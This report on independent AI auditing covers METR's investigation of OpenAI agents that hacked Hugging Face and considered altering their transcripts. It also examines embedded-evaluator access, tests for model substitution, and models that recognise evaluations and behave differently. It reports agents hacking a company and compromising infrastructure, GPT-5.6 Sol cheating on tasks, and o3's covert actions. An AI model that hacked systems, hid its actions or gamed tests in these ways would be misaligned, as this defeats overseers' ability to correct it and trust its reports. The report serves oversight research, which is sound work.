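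Some figures depend on definitions, even when the tools are reliable. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

The findings therefore deserve different degrees of trust. The size of the message board and the cooperation of hundreds of agents are well established, because METR had most of the messages. The account of the agents' motives is plausible but depends more on which passages the AI tools chose. Conclusions about what did not happen are the weakest. METR's searches found little deception aimed at OpenAI's staff, but METR warns that they could have missed a few much stronger examples.

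### What the investigation left out

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It sets out the questions that a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely match questions in that post. Three other topics from the post were out of scope:

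- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it

Transcripts of the attack would not have been enough to show whether the behaviour was part of a pattern or where it came from. To look for a pattern, investigators need logs from other projects and earlier dates. To trace the behaviour's origin, they need training records and a series of checkpoints to see when it first appeared.

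The question about worse behaviour calls for experiments on the model itself. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes several. In one, researchers would retrain the model on invented documents so that it believed a new law would lead to its investigation and possible deletion if it hacked an outside company. They would then test whether it still did so. In another, they would test whether it would give up a reward to get deployed. Transcripts cannot replace such experiments because they only record what the agents did in one situation. OpenAI had a sound safety reason to lock the model away, but doing so also prevented the experiments needed to answer these questions.

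The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI told the researchers that heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage on 4 July and that its staff opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July the company replaced the affected system, which erased an earlier message board, and on 7 July it allowed the experiments to restart. METR could not assess whether the company should have waited longer, because the seven questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had also said publicly that agents had used such message boards in training since May and compromised the company's infrastructure after 13 July, but both subjects were out of scope.

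OpenAI described more of its own conduct in a 37-page report, released on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore had an outside account of the agents' behavior, but had to rely on OpenAI for an account of the company's conduct.

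One commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, does not need an airline's permission to choose its questions. METR did need OpenAI's permission, but it considers the investigation an excellent precedent, partly because OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI was under no obligation to admit anyone, and it supplied more evidence each time the researchers showed that they needed it. But it could have stopped after the first two days, when the researchers had too little evidence for confident conclusions.

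### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. It compared the six to resident bank examiners, who work for long periods inside the banks they supervise. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

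On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms.

Apollo Research has the broadest planned assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining the four claims about subversion. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewards and another on tests, internal use and detection.

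METR will first study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes, which makes reward hacking possible. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed. It can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within that run. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is planned.

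Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can read the raw chain of thought of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan to follow this with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity means. It will help to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz fairly remarks that this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a project whose main audience is the developer gives the public less assurance than one designed to check the developer's claims.

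The table compares these arrangements with the Hugging Face investigation. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | What is open to them | Who sets the questions | Who decides on further access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, one message board, conversations with researchers | Both sides, within dates set by OpenAI | OpenAI |
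| METR at Anthropic | Six people | "Employee-like" access | – | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | The four claims match Apollo's own proposal, but the scope is in dispute | OpenAI, in talks with Apollo |
| METR at OpenAI (first assessment) | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, within that run | – |
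| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety arguments | Transluce, within OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models' internal activity | – | – |

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The November terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, although it will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had. Its statement is strong evidence because Transluce has agreed to the terms and has little reason to play down its own access.

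Contact with staff is one of the main differences. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

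These restrictions matter because much of what a company knows about its models is not in formal records. An evaluator who hears from an engineer that a test broke in the spring, or that staff usually ignore a certain alarm, knows which logs to request. The METR researchers at OpenAI in August depended on such conversations even to understand how their datasets had been created. An employee may also hesitate to raise a concern if the evaluator then has to notify the company.

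OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the systems in each project, and employees probably cannot open every file in a large company either. The September promise still implied more than the November terms provide, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without getting permission first.

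Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots are happening at all, with credible partners and without any legal requirement, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes they will lead to fuller access.

### Apollo's complaint about its scope

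In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had previously said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he described as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) includes both replies and a memo in which Nightingale argues that the access on offer is less than OpenAI announced in November and too little to assess the four claims.

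Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to widen the access later, and the November announcement did divide Apollo's work into two stages. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, as well as training checkpoints and monitoring systems. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it is hard to reconcile with that list. In the quoted reply, Chen does not say what access OpenAI intended to give.

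The scope limits what Apollo could conclude, however good its work. If Apollo examined only one part of one model's training and found no reward for subversion, the claim about training would remain unproven for the rest of that training and for every other model. Apollo also could not tell from training records alone whether a model had attempted subversion during internal use, which is a separate claim it is supposed to assess.

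As of early December, Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing a list of the models, training stages and records that Apollo may examine, and when they will be available.

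## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator that gets all the access it asked for must still show that its findings apply to the model people use. There are three reasons they might not. The company running the service may have replaced the model with another, which is called model substitution. The developer may give auditors different answers from those other users get. Or the tested model may be the one in use but behave differently because it detects the test.

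Statistical tests can expose many cases in which a developer gives auditors a different model from the one in use. Special hardware or cryptography could in principle rule out both this substitution and special answers for auditors. Neither approach helps with evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since the tested model is the one in use.

### Comparing two sets of answers

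Companies usually substitute models to save money. Many sell access to the same open model, and a company can cut its costs by running a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such substitutions that needs only the text of the answers. Even a service running the advertised model gives varying answers to the same question, so the test compares two sets of answers rather than single answers.

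1. The auditor chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the service, using the same settings. The reference in this case was the set of weights that Meta had published for its Llama models, which the researchers ran themselves.
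3. The auditor computes a distance between the two sets. The similarity of two answers to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance is then

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service),

where each *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources named.

4. The auditor compares *D* with chance. One way is to mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles and compute *D* again, about a thousand times. If the real *D* is larger than almost all of these, the two sources probably differ.

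Suppose that, on average, two reference answers share 12 characters, two of the service's answers share 14, and a reference answer and a service answer share 11. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If only 3 of 1,000 random deals produce a distance of 4 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In trials with known changes, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical mark to the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

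In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce fewer than one failure in 31 tests on average. All four of Perplexity's services failed, and the answers from one differed from the reference about as much as those of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded that company. The results are too old to show what these companies serve today.

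A failed test also doesn't reveal the cause. The service might have quantised the model, added a watermark or handled a setting incorrectly.

An auditor of a closed model needs another reference. To check a reseller, the auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. To check for changes over time, the auditor can use answers saved earlier. For example, an evaluator under contract could save a few hundred answers from the release candidate and send the same prompts to the public service after launch. A difference would show that something had changed, though possibly only the hidden instructions.

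### Resellers of closed models

The evidence of deception is stronger for resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini. Customers use them because they are cheaper or because the developer does not sell to their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers.

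Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84% of the questions on a medical benchmark through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers tested closely. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its style of answering, and three more differed substantially from the official version. The resold models' measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes almost twice as high, so a safety researcher using these services could have wrongly judged the official model safe or unsafe.

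Zhang and colleagues caution that when a service fails a check, a match with another model's style supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it or show what the seller intended. They do not extend their findings to the other 14 services.

### What these tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways a dishonest provider could escape detection. Quantisation alone defeated several detection methods. Software trained to recognise a model's writing could distinguish a quantised copy from the original only about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little help either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

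The equality test also performed poorly. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when a quantised copy supplied only a fifth of the answers and the original model supplied the rest, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. Comparing answers word for word is also unreliable, because it can make the same model look like a different one. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 questions to several providers. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

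Replacing the original model with a quantised copy that is hard to distinguish from it often doesn't harm average quality. But an audit may concern a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, and a copy with almost the same benchmark score could have that fault more or less often.

A model's word probabilities reveal small changes to the model much better than its text output does. However, the auditor needs a copy of the real model for comparison, and the provider has to supply the probabilities, which Anthropic's API did not do in March 2025.

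### Newer tests and honest variation

Several newer tests need fewer queries or are harder for a provider to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from the service with many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. The test can use ordinary-looking questions, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

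Two other tests also work on closed models and use the developer's API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they can recall. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models have different favourites, so 50 answers to each of five such questions produce a recognisable pattern. An audit costs less than five cents once the auditor has a stored reference. But Miao and colleagues found that even a minor change in settings could make some genuine models fail, and the test cannot tell such a change from a substitution.

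Honest providers often choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow or how strongly to discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the tests of Gao and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of answers.

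*API-TAIL* uses a different signal. A change of settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising to the real model, whereas partial substitution produces a few individual answers that are very surprising. The auditor scores each answer by

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*V*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *V*ₜ is the variance. The auditor first adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the scores balance around zero. The next step is to count the answers with a score above 3 and compare the count with the number that honest configurations produce.

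With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 arrangements, and it wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. Substitutes from another developer were easy to catch, while an older release of the same model was the hardest. When requests used ordinary settings and lengths, the test caught the older release 69% of the time if one company hosted it, and never if the answers came from the developer's own platform. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider never serves an older release.

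### Answers prepared for the auditor

A provider can serve the real model and still mislead an audit by treating the auditor's requests differently. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the advertised model. A developer may also know which account belongs to the evaluator. In the swapped-answer experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a detector that was given only the model's decisions could not identify false ones at all.

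The obvious defence is to repeat part of the audit from accounts that the developer cannot link to the auditor, using questions like those ordinary users ask. The auditor can then use the equality test to compare the answers from the known and unknown accounts. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study, in case the services changed in response.

An evaluator who tests a model before release must wait until launch to compare the results with those from ordinary accounts. Covert accounts may also breach the terms of service. A safe harbour that requires researchers to identify themselves in advance would let the developer recognise their accounts, unless the approving body kept the account names from the developer.

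### The Llama 4 variants

The best-known case in which the tested and released versions of a model differed involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta attributed the score in its fine print to an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Neighbouring models often had similar scores, so the fall in rank exaggerates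 the difference in quality, but anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking received a different model from the one that was ranked.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to change its own policies. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules.

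Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing was widespread. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

A company can gain from picking its highest-scoring variant even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In simulations, the researchers put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

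LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. It puts the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that any developer could test several variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published rules for testing unreleased models that month. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, a competing developer that, according to LMArena, had tested nine of its own unreleased models in 2025.

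LMArena is probably right about the size of the gain from luck. The margins of error on the identical copies were about plus or minus 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. The best of 10 identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, not 100. But the size of this gain does not answer the complaint about disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that LMArena's reply did not address companies picking their best score and quietly withdrawing the rest. Luck also does not explain the Maverick case, because the two versions were different.

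Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the remark and adds that LeCun was hardly involved with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Meta had denied a separate accusation that it trained the models on test questions.

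Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed shortly before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. Arena marks the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release. These votes are a stronger safeguard than the developer's confirmation because they are based on the released model.

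### Fingerprints, enclaves and proofs

Technical methods could replace that written promise with evidence an outsider can check. They prove different things, and all need the developer's cooperation.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | The file of weights | A short string of characters | Whether two files of weights are identical |
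| Secure enclave | The developer's weights and the auditor's tests | Results, with a signed record of what ran | These tests gave these results on these weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, a published commitment to them, and a question | An answer and a proof | The committed weights produced this answer |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which can serve as a fingerprint of a model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. If an auditor publishes the fingerprint of the model it tested, anyone who downloads an open model can check whether their copy matches. For a closed model, a fingerprint commits the developer to one set of weights but doesn't show which weights answered a particular question. Fingerprints also can't measure similarity, because a quantised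 copy has a different fingerprint even if it behaves almost identically.

#### Running the test in an enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how an audit could use one. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test program and questions. The enclave keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. It runs the test, and the hardware signs a record that identifies the model and the program. The results go into a public register. A prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

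To show that the public uses the same model, the developer would also have to run it in enclaves when serving ordinary customers, and let them check the signed record. Cai and colleagues measured how much an enclave slows Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100 chip. The enclave reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown seems acceptable for a busy service, but a test on one chip does not show that it would be for the largest commercial models, which run on many chips at once. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

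#### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that the committed weights gave this output for this input. The auditor checks the proof without learning the weights.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to make. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to make a proof for Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. At that speed, 1,000 proofs made one after another would take four and a half days, which might be acceptable for an audit but is too slow for proving every answer in a chat service.

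The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it checks the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. Its proof also contains the weights on that path, which exposes part of the model. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into a separate proof for each layer, so that many computers can share it. Its reported proof size is about 7 kilobytes per layer, but that is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, and those of Llama 2 7B are 4,096 wide.

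Similar proofs could cover how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. These estimates are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, so they do not show that anyone has proved a complete training run at that size. The developer computes the commitment to the released weights once and can reuse it in later audits.

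#### What a valid proof leaves open

If a fingerprint covers only the weights, a developer can change the filters or hidden instructions and still pass the check. The commitment has to include every part of the deployed model that affects the finding.

Even then, no proof can show that the auditor chose the right tests. If the Mount Sinai doctors had run their study of ChatGPT Health in an enclave, the signed record would have proved that the system gave those answers to those prompts, but not that requiring single-letter answers was a fair way to test medical advice. METR knew which model it was testing when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks, but still could not reliably estimate the model's abilities.

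### Models that recognise a test

These proofs would all still hold for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its weights do not change. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use better than chance, though it is hard to say how much better because the result depends on the method.

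*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this ability, built from transcripts of current safety tests and of real use. It identified two sources of error in earlier measurements, the choice of model that wrote the real-use transcripts and the wording of the question. The choice of model accounted for 11% of the variation in results and could change which model appeared most aware. A prompt that worked well for one model could reduce another's score to near chance, so a low score may reflect only a poorly worded prompt.

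A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises the evidence, which is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it believes it is being observed, and found a gap above 1% in only five. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In Apollo Research's experiment on o3, however, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks.

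These findings can all be correct, because they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect for each model and test, rather than apply a standard correction. Most of the evidence is in English, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* extends the question to five Indian languages.

A simple calculation shows why the measurement matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it does not, and that it suspects a test in a share *q* of conversations. The overall rate is

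*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If a model shows a behaviour at a rate of 1% when it is suspicious (*a*) and 5% when it is not (*b*), and it is suspicious in 60% of test conversations, the auditor will measure 2.6%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, the rate among users will be 4.8%, almost twice as high. Correcting for this requires an accurate estimate of *q*, the share of conversations in which the model is suspicious. Estimates based on remarks in the chain of thought can be too low, as they were for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Conversations that arouse suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as being more extreme, so the auditor cannot assume that suspicion explains the whole difference between *a* and *b*.

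Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. The tool from Li and colleagues works with any evaluation written for Inspect, a widely used testing framework, so auditors can use it to find the tests a model recognises most easily and replace or rewrite them. Auditors with white-box access can also suppress the internal patterns linked to suspicion, as Anthropic did, and repeat the test. If misbehaviour then increases, the original result was probably too favourable. If it does not, the auditor has some reassurance, provided that the method suppressed the right patterns.

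Test results can also be checked against logs of real use, which does not depend on deceiving the model. If a fault appears in 1% of test conversations and 5% of comparable real ones, the test understates how often it occurs, whatever the cause. Developers hold those logs, so for now mostly they and embedded evaluators can make this comparison.

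## Reproducing and checking an outside finding

An auditor can test the right model and still reach the wrong conclusion, so other people need ways to check the result. There are three:

- A rerun sends the same prompts to the same system and grades the answers by the same rules. It shows whether the reported numbers come out again.
- A replication tests the same claim with new prompts, preferably written and graded by another team. It shows whether the result depended on one set of questions or one group of people.
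- A validity check asks whether the test measures what the report claims. Often it takes only a careful reading of the prompts and answers.

Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic because it got 80 of 100 sums wrong. A second team reruns the test with the same sums and again counts about 80 errors. It then replicates the test with 100 new sums in the same style, and the chatbot gets 77 wrong. Both results match the original, but if all 200 sums were in Roman numerals, the chatbot may just be bad at reading Roman numerals, and the claim about arithmetic fails the validity check.

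More data cannot settle a dispute about validity. ProPublica and the developer of the COMPAS risk tool disagreed about whether the tool was fair. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how an auditing tool called AVOIR later confirmed both sides' claims, because each side used a different definition of fairness.

### Why reruns disagree

Because a chatbot's answers vary at random, two runs of the same test rarely match exactly. A second team can easily miss a rare fault that the first team found, so its failure to find the fault would not refute the original finding.

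The system or the tester's circumstances may also have changed between the two runs. The table lists the usual causes, what the original report should record for each, and how a second team can check whether it is responsible.

| Cause | What to record | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Attempts per prompt, and every answer | Repeat the test several times and compare the spread |
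| Silent update | Version name, date and time | Resend saved prompts at regular intervals |
| Retired version | Exact version, and its retirement date if known | Regrade the saved answers, since a rerun is impossible |
| Hidden instructions and filters | App or API, and any instructions the tester added | Send the same prompts through both |
| Search, memory and other tools | Which were on, and what a search returned | Switch them off one at a time |
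| Location and account | Country, language, subscription, and age on the account | Send the same prompts at the same time from matching accounts in two countries |
| Grading | Scoring guide, and each grader's marks | Have new graders mark the original answers |

Measurements from before and after a silent update help auditors identify it. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that repeatedly put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some monthly and some daily. Two tests months apart show only that something changed in between, but a record like this lets an auditor see roughly when the answers changed and whether a disputed test came before or after.

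Outsiders can no longer rerun a test on a model version once its developer retires it. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider continued access to a model after a newer one replaces it important for independent replication. Location can also prevent outsiders from running a test, as it did for the researchers in Australia who could not use ChatGPT Health.

### What published evaluations leave out

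*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany any evaluation. An audit card covers six subjects, and for each the auditor should explain the choices made and state their assumptions and limits. The researchers drew up the list of subjects from 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts.

They then scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, for how fully each covered these subjects. A score of 0 meant no information, 1 minimal information and 2 a comprehensive account.

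| Subject | Examples of what to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise, background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Version, components, purpose, what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Set-up, reasons for the method, how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Kind of access, time, computing power, money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were selected and paid, conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
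| Review and communication | Who checked the work, how to send corrections | 1.10 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the auditors' access and resources. Three gave details of how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. Four mentioned whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication. None stated what change to the model would make its results obsolete.

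The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could earn full marks on the item about review. The sample was also small and hand-picked, and mixed developers' reports on their own models with outside work, so the averages may not describe outside audits in 2026. METR's recent reports, for instance, give the dates and terms of its access.

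Missing information about resources matters most to anyone trying to reproduce a result. If one team finds no dangerous ability after five days and another finds one after twenty, both may have tested competently, but readers can see this only if both reports state the time spent. An audit card alone is not enough to repeat an audit. Staufer and colleagues leave the details of each testing method to more specialised guides, and repeating a chatbot audit would also require the exact prompts, settings and account details. They acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time that small teams may not have.

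### Did GPT-4 get worse? A dispute from 2023

Two older cases show how these checks work in practice. The models and products in them are long out of date.

In the spring of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, which OpenAI denied. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, through the API. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had apparently fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

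GPT-4 did not get worse on every task. It improved by about two percentage points on visual puzzles. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak, those figures rose to 78% in March and 31% in June, so the June version was also harder to jailbreak.

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the published questions and answers for their article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and noticed that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

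They then tested the same models on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was not. If a model says "prime" with probability *p* whatever the number, its accuracy on an equal mixture is

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½.

If one model output "prime" 97.6% of the time and another 2.4% of the time, regardless of the number, both would score 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. A test using only primes would make them appear 95 percentage points apart in accuracy.

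The transcripts supported this explanation. When asked about 19,997, the March version correctly listed the divisors to try but then, without doing any of the divisions, answered that none of them worked.

The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version put quotation marks around its code to set it apart from other text, and the automatic test failed any code that did not run exactly as written. Chen and colleagues reported this but did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. A rerun would have given the same 10%, which mostly measured formatting.

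Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper contained no evidence of a loss of ability. They argued that a model acquires its abilities mainly in a long and expensive initial training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that developers repeat regularly can change which abilities it displays. In a talk that October, they added that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

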